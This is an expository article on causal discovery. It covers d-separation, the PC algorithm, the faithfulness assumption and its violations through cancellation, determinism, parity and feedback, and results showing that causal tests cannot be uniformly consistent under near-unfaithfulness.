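# Near-violations of faithfulness and the inference of graph structure from approximate independencies

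## Graphs, conditional independence and the faithfulness assumption

Many statistical methods are designed to recover the structure of a system without intervening in it. They test which measured variables are independent of each other and use the results to infer a graph whose arrows mark direct dependence. Researchers use these methods where experiments are impossible or too expensive, in fields as different as genomics, epidemiology and space physics (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, 2019).

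These methods try to infer a graph from a table that lists whether each pair of variables looks independent, both on their own and once the values of some of the others are known. An investigator can draw only limited conclusions from the table about the graph that produced it, and hardly any without assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the table comes from the shape of the graph rather than from coincidence.

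### Reading independencies off a graph

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables joined by arrows, where following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. If an arrow runs from X to Z, then X is a parent of Z. The descendants of X are the variables one can reach from X by following arrows.

Take an old car. Let X be whether the battery has charge, Y whether there is fuel in the tank, Z whether the car starts, and W whether its owner gets to work on time. The arrows are X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W. The car sometimes refuses to start even with charge and fuel, and the owner is sometimes late for other reasons. (Those imperfections turn out to matter.)

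Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds once the third is known. For example, a car's battery charge (X) and its owner's punctuality (W) are dependent, since a flat battery makes the owner late. But once we know whether the car started (Z), the battery charge tells us nothing more about punctuality, so P(X, W | Z) = P(X | Z) P(W | Z).

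The Markov property ties such facts to the graph by requiring each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, the joint distribution must factorize along the arrows, which for the car means P(X, Y, Z, W) = P(X) P(Y) P(Z | X, Y) P(W | Z). If the arrows stand for causes, the property means that direct causes screen off remote ones. But a DAG can also be used without a causal interpretation, as a compact way to write down a distribution.

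The Markov property often implies independencies that are hard to spot directly. D-separation is a graphical rule for finding them, based on how the arrows meet at the middle variable of three along a path.

- In a chain, X → Z → W, the end variables are dependent, and they become independent given the middle one.
- A fork, X ← Z → W, behaves the same way. In a bag of mixed lead and copper pennies, to borrow a case from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, density and conductivity go together, because the metal determines both. Among the copper pennies alone they do not.
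- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, everything is reversed. Battery and fuel are independent to begin with. But if the car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Knowing the common effect makes its causes dependent.

Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also creates dependence, though it is usually weaker. For example, the owner being late is some evidence that the car didn't start.

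A set of variables S blocks a path of any length if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. Two variables are d-separated given S if S blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Spirtes and colleagues compare the variables on a path to valves in a pipe. Non-colliders start open, colliders start closed, and conditioning on a variable flips its valve. They credit Geiger, Pearl and Verma with proving that d-separation gives exactly the independencies that follow from the Markov property.

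Different graphs can imply the same independencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a three-variable example. Suppose X and Z are dependent, but independent given Y, and the other two pairs are dependent whether or not we condition on the third variable. Three graphs fit: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. Independence tests cannot distinguish them. If X and Z are instead independent, but dependent given Y, only the collider X → Y ← Z fits. All the DAGs that imply the same conditional independencies form a Markov equivalence class. Two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two parents are not joined by an edge. *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) restates this theorem.

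Those three-variable conclusions already relied on faithfulness. Under the Markov property, if the graph separates two variables, they are independent. Faithfulness is the converse. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026) defines it formally as the condition that whenever A and B are not d-separated given C, they are dependent given C. If both conditions hold, the table of independencies matches the graph's list of d-separations exactly, so the table determines the equivalence class.

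Under the Markov property alone, observed independencies could never rule out an arrow, because a graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independencies and is therefore compatible with any distribution. Inferring that no arrow joins two variables because they look independent requires a further assumption. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological principle that one should prefer a structure that implies the observed independence to one that merely permits it. Another common defence of faithfulness is that exact violations are negligibly rare.

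### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the standard procedure for getting from the table to a graph. It assumes that no unobserved variable influences two of the observed ones, and that the results of the independence tests are correct. Glymour and colleagues work through the algorithm on a graph with the same shape as the one in the car example.

The algorithm begins by joining every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges in this case. It then tests whether each edge can be deleted, conditioning first on no variables, then on one, then on two.

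| Pair | Given | Result | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | nothing | independent | deleted |
| the other five pairs | nothing | dependent | kept |
| X and W | Z | independent | deleted |
| Y and W | Z | independent | deleted |
| X and Z, Y and Z, Z and W | any remaining neighbours | dependent | kept |

Three edges remain: X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W. To orient them, the algorithm uses the separating set it recorded for each pair of variables whose edge it deleted. X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other, and the set that separated them did not contain Z. If Z were the middle of a chain or a fork, only a set containing Z could have separated them. Z is therefore a collider, and the algorithm orients the first two edges as X → Z ← Y.

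The separating set for X and W contains Z, so Z is not a collider between them. Since an arrow already runs from X into Z, the last edge must point away from Z, which gives Z → W. The algorithm has now recovered the whole graph, including the direction of every edge, which it often cannot do. On a simple chain, it would find the two edges but leave both undirected, because the equivalence class contains graphs in which those edges have different directions.

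The order in which PC runs its tests affects their statistical reliability as well as the algorithm's speed. Spirtes and colleagues point out that with 37 variables of three values each, a test that conditions on all the rest involves 3^35 combinations of values, nearly all of them absent from any real sample. PC therefore starts with small conditioning sets and draws them only from a variable's current neighbours. Glymour and colleagues estimate that it can handle tens of thousands of variables on sparse graphs, at least when the individual tests are quick to compute.

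PC permanently deletes an edge if it finds the two variables independent given any one set. The Markov property guarantees that the algorithm can find such a set for every pair that the graph does not join, and faithfulness guarantees that no joined pair has one. Missing a single dependence can cause further errors. Suppose that batteries in the sample are almost never flat, so that the dependence between X and Z is real but too weak for the test to detect. PC deletes X – Z in its first round, along with X – W, since that dependence is even weaker. This leaves Y – Z – W, with Z in the set that separated Y from W, so PC finds no collider and cannot orient either edge.

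A distribution like this one is near-unfaithful: faithful, but with some dependence so weak that it can pass for an independence.

Spirtes and colleagues describe two worse outcomes. First, a variable that wrongly loses an edge drops out of its former neighbour's conditioning sets. A later test may then lack the one variable that would have separated another pair, which leaves a false edge in the graph. Second, if the lost edge was the only link between two halves of a graph, the output implies that all the variables in one half are independent of all those in the other, even if the data clearly contradict this.

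### Three ways to be unfaithful

Exact violations come from cancellation, from determinism and from parity relations.

In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window signals the thermostat to turn up the heating, and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air. Suppose the open window cools the room by two degrees and the thermostat adds one kilowatt of heating, which warms it by two degrees. The window then affects the temperature along two paths, but the effects cancel, so the temperature is independent of the window.

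PC would delete the edge between window and temperature without conditioning on anything. Both variables remain joined to the heating, which was not in the separating set, so the algorithm marks the heating as a collider. The output has the room temperature driving the heating, the reverse of the example, and no arrow from the window to the temperature. The table of independencies would not reveal the mistake, because the collider is faithful to the same table. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, make this point about an older medical example from Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis, and the two effects could in principle cancel out.

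In a linear model the condition for cancellation is an equation in the strengths of the arrows. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, write out the three-variable case:

X₁ = ε₁, X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂, X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃,

where the ε are independent Gaussian noise terms with variance 1. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, the direct effect plus the product along the indirect path, and it vanishes when the two are equal and opposite. Cancellation can also hide inside a conditional test. X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ whenever a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃, because the dependence created by conditioning on their common effect then exactly undoes the direct one. PC would drop the edge between X₁ and X₂ and rule out a collider at X₃, which is where the true graph has one.

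Deterministic relations can violate faithfulness. Suppose a town's temperature in Celsius influences both ice-cream sales and heating bills, and a fourth variable, the temperature in Fahrenheit, is computed from it. Faithfulness implies that sales and bills are dependent given Fahrenheit, because conditioning on Fahrenheit doesn't block the path between them through Celsius. But the Fahrenheit reading determines the Celsius reading, so sales and bills are independent given Fahrenheit.

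PC does badly here. Sales are independent of the Celsius reading given the Fahrenheit reading, and of the Fahrenheit reading given the Celsius reading, so PC removes the edges from both readings to sales. It removes the edges from both readings to the bills for the same reason. The output joins the two readings to each other and leaves sales and bills unconnected to anything, although both may be strongly correlated with the temperature.

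Deterministic relations other than copying cause the same problem. If the car started exactly when it had both charge and fuel, X and Y together would determine Z. Z would then be independent of punctuality (W) given X and Y, so PC would delete the true edge Z → W. A variable that never varies also causes problems because it is independent of everything. Boeken and colleagues note that Geiger and colleagues (1990) extended d-separation to a rule called D-separation (with a capital D), which identifies some of the extra independencies when the investigator knows which relations are deterministic.

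A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one of the switches is up. Let X and Z be the positions of the switches, each independently up or down with probability one half, and let Y be the state of the light, which is the exclusive-or of X and Z. Any two of the variables determine the third, but every pair is independent, because the light is equally likely to be on or off given the position of either switch alone. PC therefore deletes all three edges in its first round and returns an empty graph.

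This example also works without determinism. Marx and colleagues add noise with a biased coin that flips the outcome with probability p below one half. All pairs remain independent, but the probability that X, Z and Y all equal 1 is p/4, where full independence would require 1/8. An investigator who looks at all three variables together can therefore tell that the empty graph is wrong, which was not possible in the window example. The relation is symmetric, so the investigator still cannot tell which of the three is the effect.

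The independence in the parity example depends on the switches being fair coins, just as cancellation depends on exact coefficients. If each switch is up 51 percent of the time, the light's correlation with either switch is about 0.02 in absolute value. The distribution is then faithful to the true graph, but a few hundred observations would probably not be enough to detect the correlation.

### Partial correlation and bits

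To say how weak a dependence is, one needs a measure of it. This literature uses two, partial correlation and conditional mutual information.

The partial correlation of X and Y given a set S is their correlation after removal of the linear effect of S. To compute it, one regresses X on S and Y on S and takes the correlation of the two residuals, as *Evaluating Independence and Conditional Independence Measures* (2022) describes. With a single control variable Z it comes to

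ρ(X,Y | Z) = (ρ(X,Y) − ρ(X,Z) ρ(Y,Z)) / √((1 − ρ(X,Z)²)(1 − ρ(Y,Z)²)).

For jointly Gaussian variables, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, and *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (2019) builds on this fact. For other distributions, the equivalence can fail completely. In the staircase light example, every pairwise correlation is zero, so the partial correlation between the light and one switch given the other switch is also zero. Yet once the other switch's position is known, the light and the first switch determine each other.

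Conditional mutual information does not have this blind spot. It is the expected value of a log-ratio,

I(X; Y | Z) = E[ log₂ ( p(X, Y | Z) / (p(X | Z) p(Y | Z)) ) ],

and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, for any kind of distribution. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One can read it as the average number of bits per observation that a code wastes if it treats X and Y as independent given Z. It is also a sum of entropies, H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z), which makes the staircase easy to work out. Any two of the three variables carry 2 bits, all three together still carry only 2, and one alone carries 1. So I(X; Y | Z) = 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit, the largest value possible for a binary variable, while the unconditional I(X; Y) is zero.

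For Gaussian variables each measure determines the other. *Efficient Neighborhood Selection for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2015) gives the formula, which in bits is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

with ρ the partial correlation. A partial correlation of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.00007 bits, one of 0.1 to about 0.007 bits, and one of 0.5 to about 0.2 bits. For small ρ the formula is close to 0.72ρ², so a tenfold drop in correlation is a hundredfold drop in bits.

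Solving the formula for ρ gives √(1 − 2^(−2I)), which makes sense for any distribution, not only Gaussians. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) uses this quantity under the name Linfoot's informational coefficient of correlation.

The conversion matters because thresholds in the literature are not all in the same units. λ-strong-faithfulness, a stricter version of faithfulness, requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some λ in absolute value. Work on latent variables tends to state its tolerances in bits, which can make them look stricter than they are. Between Gaussian variables, a tolerance of a hundredth of a bit allows a correlation of almost 0.12, which an ordinary test on a few hundred observations will often detect.

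## 1993 to 2026: why exact violations were judged negligible

In the linear three-variable model, X₁ is independent of X₃ only if a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0. The solutions form a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. A surface has no volume, so coefficients picked at random would almost certainly not satisfy the equation.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines generalised this argument in 1993. They proved that for any DAG with linear relations and Gaussian noise, the parameter values that give an unfaithful distribution have Lebesgue measure zero. (Lebesgue measure is ordinary volume, extended to any number of dimensions.) Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the same for discrete variables. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call the measure-zero result perhaps the most powerful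 and most frequently used defence of faithfulness.

### The polynomial argument

Both theorems rest on the fact that an independence which the graph does not imply imposes a polynomial equation on the parameters.

In a discrete model the parameters are the entries of each variable's table of probabilities given its parents. Take the staircase light again, but with unreliable wiring. Switch X is up with probability p and switch Z with probability q, and t₁₀, for example, is the probability that the light is on when X is up and Z is down. The light is independent of X exactly when

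p(1 − p) [ q(t₁₁ − t₀₁) + (1 − q)(t₁₀ − t₀₀) ] = 0.

With perfect wiring the bracket reduces to 1 − 2q, which is zero only if Z is a fair coin.

Meek shows that the condition always has this form. The probability of any combination of values is a sum of products of table entries. A is independent of B given C when P(a, b, c) P(c) = P(a, c) P(b, c) for all values a, b and c.

A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. With one parameter, this holds because such a polynomial has finitely many roots. The general case, known as Okamoto's lemma, follows by varying one parameter at a time. A finite graph has only finitely many independence statements, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

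The polynomial could still be zero everywhere. Ruling this out requires a single choice of parameters that makes A and B dependent given C. If the graph does not d-separate them, some path between them is open. Meek discards every arrow that the open path does not need, makes neighbours along the path dependent, and shows that the variables at its two ends are then dependent too. The 1995 proof assumed weak transitivity, which, as Boeken and colleagues note, binary variables do not always have. Meek repaired the proof in a 1998 dissertation.

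The theorems cover determinism and parity as well as cancellation. An exact copy of a discrete variable requires conditional probabilities of 0 and 1, which lie on the boundary of the parameter space. In the Gaussian model, exact copies are impossible because every noise variance must be positive.

Meek interpreted the result to mean that if the parameters of a fixed graph are drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability of getting an unfaithful distribution is zero. But Meek thought the implications for learning from data were less clear, and suggested that the interesting problems there involved near-violations.

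### Other kinds of variables

Researchers widely believed that the result held beyond Gaussian and discrete variables, but Boeken and colleagues were the first to prove it in general. Their theorems concern Bayesian networks, which consist of a DAG and a distribution for each variable given its parents.

If these distributions can take any form, volume cannot be used, because an infinite-dimensional space has no natural counterpart of Lebesgue measure. Boeken and colleagues instead use total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Among all distributions that satisfy the Markov property for a given DAG, the faithful ones form a set that is open and dense in this distance. Open means that any distribution in this class close enough to a faithful one is also faithful, and dense means that there are faithful distributions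 arbitrarily close to any unfaithful one.

The openness of the set of faithful distributions follows from a theorem that Lauritzen published in 2024. If A and B are independent given C in every distribution of a sequence, and the sequence converges in total variation, then they are also independent given C in the limit. A sequence of unfaithful distributions therefore cannot converge to a faithful one in total variation.

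To prove denseness, Boeken and colleagues start from an unfaithful network and mix a little of a faithful one into each variable's distribution given its parents. Mixing the two joint distributions instead could break the Markov property, because the choice between them would act as a hidden common cause. Let w be the share of the faithful network. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in w. It is nonzero at w = 1, so it has finitely many roots and is nonzero for every sufficiently small w above zero. Larger values of w can still produce an unfaithful independence. For example, if X and Y always have the same sign in one network and always have opposite signs in the other, and are otherwise uniform, they are independent at w = 1/2.

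This result may not hold within the restricted families that statisticians usually fit, because every model in a family can be unfaithful, for example if the family contains only models whose paths cancel. Boeken and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for conditional exponential families, a class that includes Gaussian and discrete variables and many combinations of variable types. Under their regularity conditions, the probability densities are analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Like a polynomial, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the family contains at least one faithful network, the faithful parameters are open and dense and the unfaithful ones have measure zero. The theorems of 1993 and 1995 follow as special cases. Some simple models fall outside the conditions,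 such as an exponentially distributed X with a gamma-distributed child whose shape parameter is proportional to X.

Total variation is also an odd standard of closeness for measured data. Rounding a continuous variable to the tenth decimal place moves its distribution by the maximum possible distance, though no instrument could detect the change. The weak topology better reflects the differences we can detect from data. Two distributions are close in it if bounded continuous functions have similar averages under both.

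Conditional independence is not preserved under limits in the weak topology. If we store the value of X in the far decimal places of Z, Z changes too little to measure, but X then gives no further information about Y once Z is known. Any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given a continuous Z is therefore arbitrarily close to distributions in which they are independent given Z, so the set of faithful distributions is not open.

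Boeken and colleagues recover the result by setting limits, shared by the whole class, on how large the conditional densities can be and how abruptly they can change. This rules out constructions that rely on decimal places. The theorem for exponential families also holds in the weak topology, and all the results extend to networks with unobserved variables if one requires faithfulness only among the observed ones.

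Under the same limits, there is a consistent test of conditional independence, meaning that its error probability goes to zero for each fixed distribution as the sample grows. With such a test, PC and FCI, a relative of PC that allows for unobserved common causes, both converge to the correct answer on an open and dense set of networks. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that without some regularity condition, no consistent test can control its rate of false alarms.

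However, none of these theorems gives the width of the margin, and near-unfaithful distributions count as faithful in all of them. An open and dense set also need not have a large volume. Boeken and colleagues mention the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set, which fills half the length of the interval from 0 to 1 even though its complement is open and dense. A layer around a sheet of zero volume has positive volume, as Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 for weak dependencies. Boeken and colleagues therefore accept that strong faithfulness, unlike faithfulness, is not typical in the measure-theoretic sense.

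### Stability

Judea Pearl defends faithfulness without using volumes. He calls a distribution stable if all its independencies would survive any change in the model's parameters that leaves the arrows the same. Independencies that come from the graph pass this test. The independence between the open window and the room temperature fails it, because if the heater were ten percent stronger, opening the window would warm the room by a fifth of a degree, and the two variables would be dependent.

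Philosophers disagree about whether stability is a separate condition from faithfulness. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, treats stability as stronger, while Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, knows of no case in which one holds without the other. Under Pearl's definition, Weinberger is right about Gaussian and discrete networks. Every DAG has some parameters that produce no extra independencies, so no extra independence survives every change of parameters.

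The argument is attractive because conditions do vary, and an independence that persists when they vary is more likely to come from the structure. But Zhang and Spirtes point out that a slight change in the parameters can also destroy a weak dependence, so a near-unfaithful distribution is unstable in a sense too. If fragility is a reason to discount cancellations, it should also be a reason not to rely on very weak dependencies.

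### Where the parameters come from

The step from measure zero to probability zero assumes a smooth distribution over the parameters of a given graph. The graph has to be given first because a model without an arrow from X₁ to X₃ is just the three-arrow model with a₁₃ = 0, and those parameters also have measure zero. An investigator who put a smooth distribution on the parameters of the three-arrow model would therefore have to conclude that no arrow is ever missing. To infer a missing arrow from an independence, the investigator must assign positive prior probability to missing arrows but not to exact cancellation.

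Andersen objects to the assumption of a smooth distribution. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them constantly because they don't draw numbers at random from the number line. Organisms don't get their parameters at random either. Sea slugs in estuaries face large swings in salinity, but according to Andersen, ion pumps and a sealable mantle keep their internal salinity independent of the water's over the range in which they live. Slugs with badly balanced mechanisms would have left fewer offspring, so balanced parameters would become common however rare they were at first.

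Andersen's general argument seems better than the example. Andersen quotes the physiologists Berger and Kharazova, who found that the concentrations of sodium and potassium in the animals' cells both drop at low salinity and increase at high salinity. The concentrations therefore depend on salinity, and the pumps seem to hold steady the balance between the two ions. But Andersen also argues that exactness matters little in practice. If a system recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the data will show an independence even though the disturbance has an effect.

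Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover objected that people also cancel effects on purpose. Daniel Steel gives the example of a city that improves its roads, expects faster driving and more deaths, and hires just enough police to prevent the increase. Steel adds that this ensures a cancellation only if the city can control the parameters and nothing else makes them vary.

Weinberger replies that if two parameters match, and not by coincidence, something must have made them match, and such models leave it out. In the city, whatever makes speeding dangerous affects deaths directly and also affects speeding, through the council's decision about the police, so the model should include it as a common cause. The council could also have done nothing, and then the effects would not have cancelled, so roads and deaths are dependent in the larger model. With evolved systems the problem is selection, because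 biologists sample the survivors, and the effects would not cancel on average in a population that included the dead.

This reply may save faithfulness as a principle, but it is not much help to an investigator whose data contain only survivors, or only cities that hired the right number of police. PC will still make the same mistakes on those data. The reply only attributes them to the failure of a different assumption, that the data omit no common causes and involve no selection.

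### Feedback

Control by feedback is harder to explain away. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller that tries to hold a quantity P at zero against an outside disturbance D. The controller's output O keeps changing for as long as P is off target:

dO/dt = −kP, P = O + D.

Kennaway set k to 100, let D drift slowly and at random with a standard deviation of 1, and ran the system for 1,000 simulated seconds.

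| Pair | Direct connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | none | −0.999 |

Kennaway estimates that correlations below about 0.05 are not significant in a run like this. An investigator who treated the first two correlations as zero would connect the controller directly to the disturbance and omit the quantity that links them.

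P is proportional to the rate of change of O, and Kennaway proves that, under mild conditions, a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change in the long run. Changing k does not affect this result, so neither the measure-zero argument nor the stability argument helps. The typicality theorems also do not cover this system, because O and P influence each other and the graph therefore contains a loop. Boeken and colleagues leave open whether models with loops are typically faithful.

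Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that violations of this kind are widespread and that the traditional defences do not apply to them. Homeostasis, the regulation of a quantity against outside disturbances, does not work by two paths cancelling. Weinberger still thinks these violations are harmless if each model describes the right time scale. The weather affects the temperature of a room with a good thermostat over seconds but not over hours, so a model of the longer period is correct to omit the arrow from weather to temperature, while a model of the shorter period must include it.

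That seems right for missing arrows, but the algorithms also have to orient the arrows that remain. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study systems in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its original value. They show that causal discovery algorithms can orient arrows misleadingly in such systems.

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025) argues that standard examples of homeostatic and feedback mechanisms do not keep the regulated variable constant. In Kennaway's simulation, too, P remains slightly correlated with the disturbance D. Because O and P are uncorrelated, the correlation between P and D equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which is 1/23, or 0.043. A correlation of that size would need roughly 2,000 independent observations to reach significance at the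 5 percent level, or about 200,000 if the controller suppressed disturbances ten times better.

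## 2003: no sample size guarantees the right answer

Any fixed dependence, however weak, shows up in a large enough sample, so PC finds the right equivalence class in the limit for every faithful distribution. But an investigator doesn't know in advance how weak the weakest dependence is, and so can't tell how large the sample needs to be. Robins, Scheines and colleagues proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that in many settings no sample size is large enough for all faithful distributions, even if the investigator only cares about large effects.

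Two of the four authors, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, had helped create these methods. The other two, James Robins and Larry Wasserman, came from biostatistics and statistics, where the usual view was that nobody can consistently estimate a causal effect from observational data without measuring every common cause and knowing the order of events. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had proved in 1993 that one sometimes can, but the two sides meant different things by "consistently".

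### The smoking example

Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year and Y a measure of disease some time later. Z stands for all the common causes of the two, which nobody has measured. Each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise terms are Gaussian, and

X = aZ + ε_X, Y = bX + cZ + ε_Y.

The effect of smoking is b, so raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by b standard deviations. The correlation between X and Y is b + ac, the effect plus the contribution of the common causes. With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the correlation is zero, because Z makes people smoke more but protects them from disease, and its contribution exactly cancels the effect of smoking.

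An investigator who assumes faithfulness will conclude from these data that smoking is harmless. Z comes before X and X before Y, so there are three possible arrows and eight possible graphs. X and Y are independent in three of the graphs, none of which has an arrow from X to Y. They are dependent in the other five, four of which have the arrow. So the investigator answers "no effect" if X and Y look independent and "no conclusion" if they look dependent.

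Faithfulness rules out b = 0.72, but it allows values very close to it.

| b | Correlation of X and Y | Observations needed to detect it half the time, at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.01 | 38,000 |
| 0.721 | 0.001 | 3.8 million |
| 0.7201 | 0.0001 | 380 million |

All three models are faithful, and smoking is about equally harmful in each. For any sample size n, one can set b to 0.72 + 0.1/√n. A test at the 5 percent level then detects a dependence in 5.1 percent of samples, compared with 5 percent if X and Y were independent. In the other 95 percent or so, the investigator declares smoking harmless. A better test would not help, because the data have almost the same distribution in both cases.

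### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Robins and colleagues define a test as a rule that takes a sample and returns "no effect", "effect" or "no conclusion". Only a wrong definite answer counts as an error. A test that always returned "no conclusion" would never make an error, so they consider only nontrivial tests, which must return a definite answer with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, for at least one distribution in the model.

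The two kinds of consistency differ in the order of their quantifiers. Glymour (2009) writes these out for estimators in *Causation and Statistical Inference*. Let θ be the true value of the effect and θ̂(N) the estimate from N observations.

- Pointwise consistency: for all δ, ε > 0 and every θ, there is an n such that for all N > n, Pr(|θ̂(N) − θ| > δ) < ε.
- Uniform consistency: for all δ, ε > 0, there is an n such that for all N > n and every θ, Pr(|θ̂(N) − θ| > δ) < ε.

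In the pointwise version, the required sample size n can depend on θ, which, as Zhang and Spirtes note, is what the investigator is trying to find out. In the uniform version, a single n works for every θ, so one could in principle calculate it before collecting any data.

Because no test can detect arbitrarily small effects, the definition of uniform consistency for tests starts by choosing some δ above zero. The test then only has to avoid returning "no effect" when the effect is at least δ. Ordinary tests of association are uniformly consistent because the associations they miss in large samples are all small. In the smoking example, however, the effect is large even though the association is small.

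For the case where smoking and illness are both yes-or-no variables, Robins and colleagues give a simple test that is pointwise consistent. It takes the difference in illness rates between smokers and non-smokers, and answers "no effect" if the absolute difference is below √(log n / n), where n is the sample size, and "no conclusion" otherwise. The threshold is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 people and 0.4 for a million. It shrinks to zero, so any fixed nonzero difference eventually exceeds it, but it shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so differences due to chance eventually fall below it. For each faithful distribution in which smoking has an effect, the test therefore stops giving the wrong answer at some sample size, but that size can be arbitrarily large.

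### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem concerns three variables in a known order, where X and Y are binary and Z takes finitely many values. If Z is unobserved, then under the Markov property and faithfulness, some tests of whether X affects Y are pointwise consistent, but none are uniformly consistent. Without faithfulness, no test is even pointwise consistent.

The proof supposes that a nontrivial, uniformly consistent test exists. Such a test must settle on a definite answer for some distribution. Robins and colleagues then construct a second distribution for which that answer is wrong, although data from the two distributions look the same or nearly the same.

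If the test returns "effect", they give Z four values, one for each combination of X (smoking) and Y (illness), and let Z determine both variables. X and Y have the same joint distribution as before, but X now has no effect on Y. The test uses only X and Y, so it still returns "effect".

If the answer is "no effect" and X and Y are associated, they attribute the whole association to an effect of X and make Z an irrelevant coin flip. If X and Y are independent, they need a cancellation. Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers fall ill. A population of 1,000 with a hidden trait could produce these figures:

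| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 250, none ill | almost none |
| Susceptible | 250, all ill | 500, half of them ill |

About 375 people would fall ill if nobody smoked, and about 750 if everybody did. Smoking therefore doubles the amount of illness, but smokers and non-smokers fall ill at the same rate because nearly all the resistant people smoke.

This population is unfaithful, but a slight change in the proportions makes it faithful. If the change is small enough, the distribution of a sample of n people moves by less than ε in total variation distance, so the probability of each answer changes by less than ε. So for every n, there are two faithful distributions, one with no effect and one with a large effect, that no test on n observations can reliably tell apart. As n grows, the second distribution has to be closer to an unfaithful one, but a faithful distribution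 that close always exists.

The argument applies to any procedure that uses the data, whether it tests for independence or picks the graph with the best score, for example on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Robins and colleagues add that stepwise regression, which drops variables with small coefficients, has the same problem.

The methods can also infer that an effect exists, and that inference is no safer. Suppose an investigator measures A, B and C, which occur in that order, and finds that the only independence is between A and C given B. Under faithfulness, B causes C and no hidden variable confounds the two.

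But the following model, in which B has no effect on C, gives the same pattern. All variables have variance 1, and A affects B with strength 0.5. One hidden cause adds 0.2 to the correlation between A and C, and another adds 0.3 to the correlation between B and C. The correlation between B and C is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Since the correlation between A and C is 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.4, A and C are independent given B, just as they would be in a chain where B affects C with strength 0.4. Changing the 0.3 to 0.301 makes the model faithful but hardly changes the data.

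### Estimates and confidence intervals

With Z hidden, there is no uniformly consistent estimator of the effect either, even if it is allowed to return no estimate for some samples. There are also no valid confidence intervals that come to exclude every wrong value as the sample grows. A valid 95 percent interval must contain the true effect in at least 95 percent of samples, whatever the true distribution, so its guarantee is uniform by definition. If it also came to exclude every wrong value, checking whether it contains zero would be a uniformly consistent test for an effect, which the theorem rules out.

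Wasserman's lecture notes, *Causal Inference*, conclude that the only valid confidence interval for the effect is the entire real line. An investigator with a million observations may be able to infer a graph, but cannot give the effect a margin of error that holds for all faithful distributions.

### Unknown order

The problem also arises without hidden causes if the investigator doesn't know the order of the variables. In the car example, PC could orient the last arrow, from the car starting to the owner's punctuality, because battery charge and punctuality were independent given whether the car started.

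A second graph reverses that arrow, so that punctuality affects whether the car starts, and adds arrows from charge and fuel to punctuality. This graph is absurd, but an algorithm without background knowledge has to consider it. It joins every pair of variables except charge and fuel, which are independent in the original too, so with the right parameters it can reproduce the original distribution exactly. Those parameters are unfaithful to the new graph, but there are faithful ones arbitrarily close to them. Robins and colleagues use two graphs of this shape to prove that, even with all four variables measured and no hidden causes, there is no uniformly consistent test of whether the effect of the third on the fourth has a given nonzero size.

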